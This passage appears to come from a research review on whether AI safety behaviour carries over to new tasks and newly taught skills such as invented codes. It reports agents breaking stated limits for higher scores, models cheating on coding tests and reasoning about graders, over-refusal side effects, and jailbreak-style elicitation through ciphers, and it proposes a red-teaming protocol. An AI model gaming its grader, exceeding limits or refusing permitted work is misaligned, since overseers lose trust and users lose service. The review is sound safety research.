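| 0.05 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 5 |

Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the two constants numerically for random systems with four and eight dimensions, many of which broke the theorem's assumptions. The safe rule was consistently sharper, so the conclusion seems to hold well beyond the cases they can prove.

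It is less clear that a higher constant makes the safe rule harder to learn. Take the one-dimensional system with *a* = 0.2 and set *B*, *D* and *R* to 1. Let *q* be the penalty for displacement and *c* the share of the displacement that the agent's action removes. The worst disturbance is a push that keeps coming in the same direction, and for *c* up to 0.2, the cost it causes is proportional to

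(*q* + *c*<sup>2</sup>) / (0.8 + *c*)<sup>2</sup>

This is smallest when *c* = 1.25*q*, so the safe teacher's correction is a straight line until it cancels everything that would have carried over. The plain teacher's correction follows from a standard equation for the same system:

| Penalty *q* | Plain correction | Safe correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
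| 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.188 |

As the penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the safe correction changes about seven times as much as the plain one, but both roughly triple. The safe teacher acts more strongly in every task because it is guarding against a persistent push, and this difference in scale explains most of the difference in how much the corrections change. A student who learned the safe rule from two tasks could easily extrapolate linearly to a third.

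The claim that the ratio can be arbitrarily large depends on the plain problem becoming trivial as *a* approaches zero. The system then settles almost at once by itself, so the plain teacher's correction stays near zero whatever the task. The safe rule's constant falls slightly, from 1.25 when *a* is 0.2 to 1.05 when *a* is 0.05, so the ratio doesn't grow because the safe rule gets sharper.

### Three experiments

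In each experiment, the researchers tested generalisation by training one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a plain teacher, then measuring how closely each student matched its own teacher on training tasks and on new tasks. They did not compare rewards, since safety requirements can lower the reward any agent could earn.

For linear control and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared error relative to the squared size of the correct output, multiplied by 10,000. A score of 100 therefore means an error about 10% of the size of the correct output. For customer records, it gives the percentage of actions that differed from the teacher's:

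| Experiment | Safe, seen tasks | Safe, unseen tasks | Plain, seen tasks | Plain, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, student learns *K*(*Q*) directly | 1.2 | 1,265.5 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Linear control, student learns from sample actions | 2.2 | 4,018.1 | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | 0.61 | 141.7 | 0.35 | 22.9 |
| Customer records | 16.5% | 25.9% | 15.8% | 16.9% |

In the first version of the linear control experiment, the researchers generated 80,000 tasks for ten-dimensional systems and used 80% of them for training. The safe student fitted its training tasks better than the plain student did, but its squared error on new tasks was about 90 times as large. Systems with 15 and 20 dimensions also showed large gaps.

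These errors are measured relative to the size of the correct output, so the safe teacher's stronger actions can't explain the gap. Its rule may be harder to extend because, in a system with several dimensions, the most vulnerable direction sets the worst-case cost, and a small change in the task could change which direction that is. That might produce abrupt changes like those in the drone example, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. The experiment supports the general claim about safety but doesn't test the theorem, because its systems had ‖*A*‖ set to 0.5 and the theorem's first assumption can't hold above about 0.41.

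In the second experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. The safe teacher had learned to avoid 25 forbidden boxes, one of them close to the starting point, while the plain teacher ignored them. Each student learned from flights to 30 targets and then flew to 10 new ones. Both did well on the familiar targets, but on the new ones the safe student's squared error was about six times the plain student's.

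The third experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, as an agent in web-based software for managing customer records. It had to create or update records with particular fields, such as a new account with a name, phone number and state. The model's teacher was GPT-5.2, which had a written list of seven safety rules in its safe version and no list in its plain version. For example, the safe teacher had to notify the user before saving personal data and warn the user before entering a phone number without ten digits. The researchers used 24 of the 30 types of task for training and kept the other six for testing.

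On familiar types of task with new details, both students differed from their teachers about 16% of the time. On new types, the rate rose by about 9 points for the safe student and by 1 point for the plain one. This gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs but far smaller than the gaps in the other two experiments.

### What the students had to guess

Neither the quadcopter student nor the language model was given the safety rules. The quadcopter's network received only its current state and its target, so it had to infer where the boxes were from how the safe teacher's flights curved. If a box lay on the way to a new target and no training flight had gone near it, the student had no information about it. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from missing information, which a map of the boxes would supply. In the paper's general definition of risk avoidance, the agent does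 know which states are forbidden.

The language model similarly had to infer seven rules from 168 training runs. Some of the rules were quite specific, such as the rule that a deal marked "Closed Won" must have a probability of 100. GPT-5.2, by contrast, read a list of these rules for every task. Developers can usually give an agent its rules in writing, so a student with the list in its prompt would have been a useful comparison.

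The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A student's action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's exactly. The safe teacher's actions included warnings written in ordinary English, so a sensible warning in different words would have counted as an error. Over the 270 runs the researchers collected, the safe teacher took 324 more actions than the plain teacher, about 12% of its total, and many of these were presumably warnings. If the safe student often worded them differently on new tasks, that could account for most of the 9-point gap. On familiar tasks, the safe student matched its teacher as well as the plain student matched its own, so it could apparently reproduce the wording. But a new type of task can require a warning the student has never seen. The researchers had built automatic checks for rule violations, and reporting how often each student broke a rule would show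 more clearly how well safe conduct carried over.

Model size matters too. A model with a billion parameters may copy the form of its teacher's actions without learning the reasons for them, whereas a much larger one might learn that a ten-digit rule for phone numbers applies wherever a phone number appears. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger student.

Imitation is also only one way to teach safe conduct. An agent that learns by trial and error can discover what happens when it breaks a rule, which an imitator of a careful teacher never sees. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found that reinforcement learning on stated permission limits carried over to unseen tasks. Slutzky and colleagues list their restriction to imitation as a limitation, and no published reply to their argument seems to have appeared yet. A revised version of their paper concludes more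 cautiously that the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complex way than the plain way does. The evidence supports that conclusion much better than the claim that safety is always harder to generalise.

### One rule for every task

The safety requirements in these experiments are closely tied to their settings. Honesty is different because its core rule, not to assert what you believe to be false, is the same in every task. An agent follows it by comparing what it is about to say with what it believes, whether it is writing code or booking a flight. An agent that had learned this rule, rather than just honest behaviour in a number of separate tasks, would have little more to learn about honesty when the task changed.

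Honest conduct can even be less sharp than conduct that aims to please. If two users with opposite political views ask the same factual question, an honest agent gives both the same answer, while an agent that wants to please reverses its answer from one user to the other. The honest rule therefore has a Lipschitz constant of zero with respect to the user's opinion. Slutzky and colleagues' argument does not rule this out, because their theorem concerns one particular kind of safety.

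But a short rule can still be hard to apply. GPT-5.2's rules for customer records also applied to every task in that setting, and they were no harder to state when the task changed. The student's difficulty was recognising which situations called for them. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. In one example, a parent plans to pack melon balls for a ten-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. It is simple, public knowledge that melon balls are a choking hazard for small children, but the parent hasn't asked about choking, so the model has to realise that the fact applies. Honesty raises similar difficulties when a true statement is misleading, or when an agent has to decide whether an omission matters.

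A general reminder seems to help across many kinds of task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios and found an average failure rate of 47.1%. Adding explicit reminders about safety and the limits of the agent's authority reduced failures for most types of risk. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with tools, a prompt that stressed safety likewise helped all six models. In both cases the models could apply a general instruction without demonstrations for each task, although many failures remained.

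Neither study isolates honesty, though the flattery test in the letter code comes closer. Both models failed it more often in the code than in English, but harmful examples may explain part of the increase. So a value that is easy to state may still have less influence in an unfamiliar notation.

Theory also gives mixed support to the idea that a single general property would avoid the problem. A research summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, defines safety as not resisting shutdown, which means the same thing in every task. It models environments as Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions affect the probability of each next state. The property is stable in two cases, meaning that if certain policies accept shutdown in one environment, the corresponding policies in a similar environment also accept it. One of these cases rests on constraints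 that hold for various models, including language models. But in other natural cases, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce a policy that never shuts down.

How sharply safe conduct changes between tasks also depends on how an agent represents them. "Delete my drafts" and "delete her drafts" differ by one short word, but usually only the first is fine. An agent that compares requests by their wording would represent these two as nearly the same, so the right response changes abruptly between them. An agent that keeps track of who owns the files would represent them as far apart, which would make the same change in conduct much less sharp.

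Slutzky and colleagues think it is more promising to look for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution than to train on more examples from a limited set of tasks. With the letter code, Llama 3 8B gave far fewer harmful answers when it first restated each request in English, which provides some indirect support for this idea. Restating a request keeps its meaning but puts it into a form in which earlier safety training already lets the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

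## Training meant to make values cover new skills

Developers have tried to make safety training generalize beyond its examples by giving the model more varied tasks, teaching it about good conduct before the later stages of training, having it reason from written principles, and training it to respond the same way to different forms of a request. Most tests of these methods use a topic, workflow or wording that was left out of training. The model can usually read this new material easily, so these tests are easier than one that uses a code the model has just learned from its prompt.

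### Penalties for breaking stated limits

Shen trained agents in simulated jobs where they could do acceptable work within the rules but would score higher by breaking them. In one job, the agent completes computing tasks using its own machine and an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send to the service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, so an agent that ignores it gets more done.

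Shen trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, by reinforcement learning. Some copies were rewarded only for their task score. Others also lost a fixed amount if they broke a rule at any point:

reward = task score − λ × violation

Here "violation" is 1 for a run that broke a rule and 0 for any other run, and λ was 1. Breaking the rules gives no advantage once λ exceeds the difference between the best score available by breaking them and the best available by following them. In one job, the best rule-abiding score was 0.87 and a run that broke the rules could score 0.91, so a penalty of 0.05 would have put that run below the best rule-abiding one. Shen gave the agents no examples of good conduct and no procedure for reasoning about the rules.

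The table shows the share of runs in which an agent broke a rule. The agents in the first four rows had trained on the outside-service job and on a job allocating resources. Those in the last row had trained only on repairing software and publishing valid evidence that it worked:

| Test | Before training | Trained on score alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside service, one shared cap | 27% | 75% | 8% |
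| Outside service, a separate cap for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Publishing results while the evidence rules change | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| The same, with permissions also withdrawn and restored | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Allocating resources, after training on software repair | 60% | 75% | 56% |

Safe conduct carried over well to the separate caps, which the agents had not seen in training, and to reworded versions. Under the stricter caps, the penalty-trained agent profited from a violation in none of 144 runs with the original wording and in one of 144 runs with a paraphrase.

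The training transferred much less evenly between different kinds of job. The agent trained on software repair broke no rules in 48 runs of that job, but it overspent in 27 of 48 allocation runs, compared with 29 before any training. On a further set of allocation tasks, the trained and untrained models each broke the rules in 39 of 62 runs. Shen stresses the comparison with the agent trained on score alone, which broke them in 46. But that difference arose mostly because training on score alone increased rule-breaking, and the penalty did very little to make the agent obey an unfamiliar limit.

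Training on the two resource jobs carried over better to the rules about evidence. Shen moved the same evidence rules to warehouses, finance, manufacturing and public services, with new tool names. In these settings, the penalty-trained agent completed the work without a violation 10 to 27 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Training on two jobs may have helped, but the experiment can't show whether it did because the target jobs also differed.

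Shen's preferred measure counts only violations that earned more than any rule-abiding run could. By that measure, the rate for separate caps is 3%, which is rather generous because the agent still broke the rule 16% of the time. The prompts also stated every rule, so an agent that does well here has learned to follow limits it can read and might still miss a harm that nobody mentioned.

### A small share of training on good conduct

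In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried to teach general traits instead of particular limits. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one OpenAI model. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data.

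The researchers then ran 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

They also trained a model only on good conduct in health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is impressive transfer from medical advice to code, though the model still cheated a lot.

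Training on conversations about difficult situations was not enough to improve the model, because the results also depended on what was rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model rewarded for good traits improved on seven of ten representative tests. Another model, trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of them.

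The researchers suspect that many kinds of good conduct depend on a model's broad tendencies. If so, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. That is higher than chance would produce, but it suggests that most of what these tests measure is specific to each test. The health experiment is better evidence for a shared tendency, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effects elsewhere.

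In an outside replication using their own data, Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on two other models. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either way, developers can't assume that the recipe works on every model.

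Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the model's conduct with tools, which they had not trained for. The model became less deceptive, but it also refused 16 percentage points more often. In cases where neither model refused, the score rose by 0.072, so the extra refusals explain only part of the gain.

### Reward-seeking as a rival lesson

A model trained on many kinds of task might learn to respect limits everywhere, but it might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

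One of its authors, Meinke (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. In reward hacking, a model does something unintended that happens to score well, whereas a reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. Such a model might consider faking a test result, decide that the grader would probably notice, and do the work properly. But if it could use a code that it believed its grader couldn't read, it would lose its main reason to behave well.

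A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why variety could matter. It covers a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each task, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Each batch of training changes the log-weight of a behaviour by

Δθ = *k* × π × *A*

where *k* is a constant of the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *A* is how far those attempts score above average on a standardised scale.

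Suppose *k* and *A* are both 1, and training uses 20 kinds of task equally often. A trick that works in only one kind, and appears in 10% of attempts there, makes up 0.5% of all attempts and gains 0.005 per batch. Reasoning about the grader can help in every kind of task, so if it appears in 10% of all attempts, it gains 0.1, twenty times as much. With only one kind of task in training, the two would gain equally.

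*Physics of RL* earlier proposed a similar hypothesis, using a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is diverse enough. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that this requires what a model learns in one environment to carry over to others. If learning to study the grader in programming tasks did not change a model's behaviour in medical ones, a general strategy would lose its advantage.

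The same arithmetic would favour honesty or respect for permissions if these were rewarded across the tasks. Variety helps whichever general strategy the rewards support, so its effect on values depends heavily on the graders. Shen's results show that a minority of tasks can be enough to support the wrong strategy. In one training mixture, breaking rules raised the score in only a quarter of the tasks, and the rest were ordinary work. After 128 updates, agents trained on the score alone still benefited from violations in 97.9% of runs on the capped outside-service job.

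Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, before any safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither study varied how diverse the training was, so their disagreement is little evidence for or against the prediction. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

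### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to shape a model's expectations before reinforcement learning begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding many synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

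If the result held for larger models, the training would be a promising way to make values cover new skills. A model that already predicted good behavior from AI systems would start with a low probability of behaving badly, whatever code or tool it was using.

OpenAI tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. Its researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chose the good action, a second on the same number in which an AI chose the bad action, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, but gave them no safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

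On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences were smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. Whether a model had read about good AI or bad AI made little difference on most tests of realistic conversation. Reading about good AI helped on a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, but the model that had read about bad AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three models' average scores as agents did not differ significantly.

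Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well in conversation as the model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could then learn good conduct more easily. That would be useful, but the documents were meant to work through a different mechanism.

The two studies differ in model size, in when the documents appeared and in the training that followed. OpenAI's researchers note that documents might work better in pretraining, in larger numbers or with different content. The later training is another obvious possible cause, for two reasons that follow from the formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. First, for the same advantage, a bad habit that appears in 9% of attempts gains only a fifth as much per batch as one that appears in 45%, so a good start can have lasting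 benefits. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". Second, if good conduct has no effect on the score, its advantage, *A*, is zero and training does nothing directly to preserve it.

It could still change through its association with something else. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

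Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the amount of the trait in an answer, *w* is how strongly training favours that answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. If blunt answers happened to do better in mathematics, bluntness would spread although nobody had rewarded it. Their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in real training runs. The developers of the Beam model likewise found that the behaviour of a model before reinforcement learning predicted its later behaviour, but that some habits became far more or less common. Values taught early therefore need continued support from later rewards, or at least rewards that don't work against them.

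The documents did not measurably reduce general ability, since all three OpenAI models scored about equally on science questions and programming contests. But their effect weakened as the tests became less like the stories the model had read. Using a new tool is very different from anything in those stories, so this approach currently has the weakest evidence of the four.

### Principles, reasons and reasoning

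In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. A model first produces reasoning and answers with the policy in its prompt. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on that reasoning and those answers, so the model has to learn what the policy says. During reinforcement learning, a separate model that can read the policy judges the answers.

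OpenAI reported that this also improved conduct on encoded requests and requests in other languages, even when the safety data contained only plain English. This is the right kind of test because the requests keep the same meaning but take a form that was absent from the safety data. But models already know common encodings and major languages from pretraining, so this test is easier than one that uses an invented code.

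Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models goes further in explaining its principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases but otherwise gives reasons for the conduct it asks for. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reasons can apply them where no rule fits, and that training on a narrow rule may teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

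The argument is sensible, but it is a prediction about training, not a result. For a fair test, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same conduct, give only one the reasons, and compare the two in situations the training never mentioned. OpenAI's midtraining experiment gives a small reason for doubt, because its documents explained why the AI chose one action over the other, and their effects still faded outside familiar situations. But the documents were fictional stories about other AI systems, which are a fairly weak substitute for principles a model learns as its own, and the experiment had no comparison group trained on the stories without the explanations.

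Later evidence suggests that reasoning helps most when a model has trouble recognising what a request means, as Llama 3 8B did with the letter code until it restated requests in English. With tools, the problem is often different, since Claude made some forbidden calls after recognising the risk. A policy on what to do when permission is unclear would help more there than restating the request.

Reasoning can also serve the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites earlier work in which o3 reasoned more about its grader as reinforcement learning went on. It also cites a study in which models wrote out their intention to cheat on programming tasks. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply its values but doesn't determine what those values are.

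Shen's agents learned to stay within limits without any prescribed reasoning about policy, so deliberative alignment isn't the only way to get transfer. Shen argues that training on safety policies doesn't directly address tasks where an agent gains by breaking a stated rule. The two methods would probably work well together, because reasoning can help a model work out which rule applies and the penalty can make following it worthwhile.

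### One answer for many forms of a request

Consistency training trains a model to respond to altered versions of a request as it responds to the plain one. If a model declines a harmful request on its own but complies when someone wraps it in a story, training pushes the second response towards the first. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described two forms of this training, one that matches the model's written answers and one that matches its internal activations. Both reduced flattery, but matching the answers did much more to prevent jailbreaks.

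The method uses the model's own answers as the correct ones, so it needs no separate answer list. This keeps the training up to date as the model improves, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did badly on the flattery test even in plain English. Training it to give the same answers in a code would make its results in the code match its poor results in English.

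Whether consistency carries over to unseen forms of a request depends on how much they differ from the forms used in training. A story wrapped around a request leaves the request in ordinary language. Training on refusals in several languages also helped in a language left out of the training, but the model already knew that language. With the letter code, only refusals written in the code helped much, and that result doesn't show whether they would help with a new code.

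Developers could train a model on many invented codes, each with its own examples in the prompt, and reward it for responding as it would in English. With so many codes, the model would gain more from learning to recover the meaning and apply its usual standards than from memorising any one code. This is plausible because reinforcement learning on many languages helped a small model translate unseen ones from material in its prompt. But that experiment trained the model to translate, which is different from learning to behave well, and it used natural languages with a good deal in common.

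Consistency should also apply only when the meaning stays the same. An agent should treat a paraphrased spending limit like the original, but act differently when the limit rises. In a matched pair of tasks, Shen's penalty-trained agent adjusted to the change, sending 9 requests to the outside service under the low cap and 17 under the high one, without exceeding either. If consistency training had taught it to ignore everything around the basic request, it would not have responded to the higher cap.

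### Prospects for a skill nobody anticipated

To behave well with a new skill, a model has to recognise what it is being asked to do, and its values have to affect what it then does. Varied reinforcement learning mostly helps with the second requirement. Reasoning and consistency training are better suited to the first, since they can connect an unfamiliar form of a request to one the model knows. Combining these methods therefore has a better chance of working than using any one alone. The combined training would cover many codes, tools and kinds of job, encourage the model to restate unfamiliar requests, and reward it for both useful work and good conduct. The experiments so far support parts of this plan, but they don't show that the methods' benefits would combine.

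The combination should also include skills for which the right response is to help. Otherwise a model could learn that anything unfamiliar is dangerous. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some movement in this direction, as their training raised refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests, where many refusals were probably right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The second increase amounts to 12 extra refusals in every thousand conversations, which matters for a product that millions of people use. But the extra refusals don't account for the main results, because the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only the cases where neither model refused.

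Shen found even less sign of excessive caution. Under the low cap, the penalty-trained agent got slightly more work done than the untrained model, scoring 0.689 against 0.675. When Shen raised the cap, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.834 for the untrained model and 0.999 for the model trained on score alone. All the jobs were legitimate, so an agent had no reason to refuse any of them. A mixture of good and bad requests might have produced more needless refusals.

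A loss of in-context learning is harder to measure. A model could resist bad influences by responding less to everything in its prompt. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested for this by adding a character description to the prompt. A careless medical character lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A careful medical character raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training had not made the model less responsive to good influences.

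The model can be selective in this way only if it can tell the two influences apart. The careless character is easy to recognise in ordinary English, but useful and harmful lessons may look much alike in a code the model has only partly learned. A model trained to resist harmful influence could then learn less from both.

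## How to test values on skills the model has just learned

The most direct way to test whether trained values apply to a newly learned skill is to teach a model a brand-new skill, check that the model has learned it, and then see whether the model's conduct changes. Li and colleagues came close to this with their letter code. A fuller test would add more controls and use many skills, so that researchers could draw conclusions about skills they had not tested.

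### Creating and teaching the skill

The tester first creates a skill that the model cannot have met in training. If pretraining covered a code, for example, the model may already connect it with the concepts that trigger refusal, and if safety training covered it, the model may have learned to refuse specific requests in it. A computer can randomly generate a table of letters, a made-up vocabulary or a simulated tool on the day of the test. The tester should also keep this material private, since later models might learn the skill from anything published online.

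Before teaching the skill, the tester should check that the model can't already use it. A strong reasoning model might work out a simple letter code without being taught it, so made-up words with arbitrary meanings are a better choice for such models.

The lessons should contain only harmless material, because examples of misconduct can themselves change a model's behaviour. The lessons still need to teach the words that the harmful requests will use. A model that has learned only coded numbers can't read a request to humiliate someone, but it could learn the word for "humiliate" from a sentence about a football team that lost 9–0.

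### Correcting for what the model can't read

Next, the tester checks whether the model can read requests like those in the safety test. For this, the tester uses harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, ideally set in the same scenarios, as Azime and colleagues did. Exam questions are a poor guide, as the tests on corrupted code showed.

The tester can also ask the model to state the goal of each harmful request in English. The tester should do this in a separate conversation, because writing out a translation can make a model more likely to refuse. Nawal and colleagues found that four small models could recover the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four languages with less training data.

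Suppose a model reads 50 of 100 coded requests and gives harmful answers to 20. Its failure rate looks like 20%. But if it can give a harmful answer only when it has understood the request, all 20 failures came from the 50 it could read:

20% / 50% = 40%

This corrected rate is the better measure of how well the model applies its values once it has the skill. It is uncertain because there were only 50 readable requests, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%.

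The calculation assumes that the model gives harmful answers only to requests it understands. If 5 of the 20 harmful answers came from requests it had misread, only 15 came from the 50 it understood, and the rate would be 30% instead of 40%. The simple division therefore gives the highest rate consistent with the two measurements.

Results from Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model can do harm without being able to state the whole goal of a request. In the four languages where their small models recovered at most 48.4% of the goals, the average rate of harmful answers was 52.7%, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same requests. A model may need only the gist, or it may repeat harmful material from a web page it has read. A tester should therefore record understanding and harm for each request instead of dividing one average by another.

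The requests a model can read may also be simpler or more blatant than the rest. For a fair comparison, the tester should calculate the plain-English failure rate on the same 50 requests.

### Comparing the new skill with plain input

The tester then gives the model each harmful request both in plain English and through the new skill. Every request needs its own conversation, because one refusal can make the next more likely. Both versions come after the same lessons, which keeps the lessons' influence constant. A further test in plain English without the lessons shows whether they changed how the model ordinarily behaves.

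A rise in harmful answers could still have several causes. The prompt is long, the lessons show an assistant that always helps, and any code might weaken refusal whether or not it is new. Extra conditions help to separate these causes. These are invented results for the same model:

| Condition | Requests understood | Harmful answers, all requests | Harmful answers, understood requests | Harmless requests refused |
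|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English alone | 100% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Plain English after irrelevant text as long as the lessons | 100% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Plain English after the lessons | 100% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Familiar code after irrelevant text as long as the lessons | 80% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| New code after the lessons | 50% | 20% | 40% | 6% |

When the requests were in plain English, neither the length of the prompt nor the lessons had much effect. With 100 requests, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. The familiar code raised the corrected rate to 10%, and the new code raised it to 40%. If both codes had reached 40%, the problem would have been with codes in general, not with newly learned ones in particular.

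The lessons might still affect the model's behaviour only when it uses the new code, as happened when Llama 3.3 70B learned different personas for different formats. Repeating the test with the same lessons in plain English wouldn't rule this out. A better check is to teach the code in two ways, once with worked examples of an assistant using it and once with only a dictionary. If failures are common only after the worked examples, the assistant's behaviour in them is a likely cause.

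The last column of the table is there to catch needless refusals. A model that declined everything in the code would give no harmful answers, but it would also have lost the skill. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, combine the two kinds of refusal in a score called refusal selectivity:

selectivity = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

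In six languages with little training data, three open models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a difference of about 34 points. One existing method for strengthening refusal scored only 6.8 in these languages because it also made the models refuse many harmless requests.

The tester should report the change in ability alongside the change in conduct, as Li and colleagues recommend for tests before a model's release. In the invented example, the share of requests understood fell from 100% to 50%, and the rate of harmful answers among them rose from 4% to 40%. Repeating the test with different amounts of teaching would show whether conduct worsens gradually or suddenly. If failures keep rising with the number of examples, the tester can estimate an intercept and an exponent, as Anil and colleagues did for long runs of harmful examples.

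### Scoring the answers

An automatic scorer can easily misread answers in an unfamiliar code or language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety filter whose training data included harmful text translated by other models. One model refused in Swahili, and a detector that searched for English phrases mistook the refusal for a translation. Its replacement compares an answer's meaning with known refusals. Real refusals received similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95, while genuine translations received 0.40 to 0.61.

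If the new skill is an invented code, the tester can decode every answer before scoring it. Answers then need at least four labels: harmful, refused, harmless but responsive, and unusable. The unusable label matters most for weak models. In the larger models Nawal and colleagues studied, real refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of the harmless answers they audited, depending on the language. Counting harmless answers as safe would therefore be less misleading for those models than for small ones.

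People should also check a sample of the labels. Aziz and colleagues compared an AI judge's labels with human labels on 600 answers. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, but the judge mistook other answers for refusals more often than it missed real refusals. Its errors therefore made the models look somewhat safer than they were.

A model can refuse in words and still attempt the forbidden action, so the tester should score text and tool calls separately. With simulated tools, the tester can count such attempts safely, as Cartagena and Teixeira did. If the tool is the new skill, the tester can give the same function a plain name in some runs and a made-up name in others.

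Tests of honesty and fairness need their own checks of competence. To test honesty, the tester can ask a factual question in the code, then ask it again in a new conversation where the user asserts a wrong answer. The tester should count only questions the model answers correctly the first time, because an error there may just mean that it misread the code. If the model answers correctly at first and then agrees with the user, it has probably given up an answer it knew.

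To measure fairness, the tester can adapt the stereotyping test from the letter code study. The tester should count how often the model chooses the person who fits the stereotype and how often it chooses the one who defies it, because a model that guesses will choose each about equally often. Each passage should also have a second version that contains the answer, to check that the model can find it in the code.

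### What sixty skills can show

Results from one code don't show how a model will behave with another. Li and colleagues also taught Llama 3 8B two variants of their letter code. The gap in harmful answers between English and the code was 64 points for the main version, 69 for the letter-pair version and 56 for the mixed version. This is encouraging evidence that the result doesn't depend on one table of letters, but all three codes replace letters by a fixed rule.

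To estimate how often unseen skills would cause failures, a tester has to draw many skills at random from a defined source, such as a program that generates vocabularies. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose a skill fails if the model gives even one harmful answer through it to any of 50 requests that it declines in plain English. If *p* is the share of the source's skills that would fail, the chance of drawing *n* skills and finding no failures is

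(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the skills from a source would fail the test, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 60 is 4.6%. A tester who finds none can be about 95% confident that the source's failure rate is below 5%. When there are no failures among *n* skills, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure among the 60 would raise the bound to just under 8%, and reaching a bound of 1% takes 299 skills without any failures.

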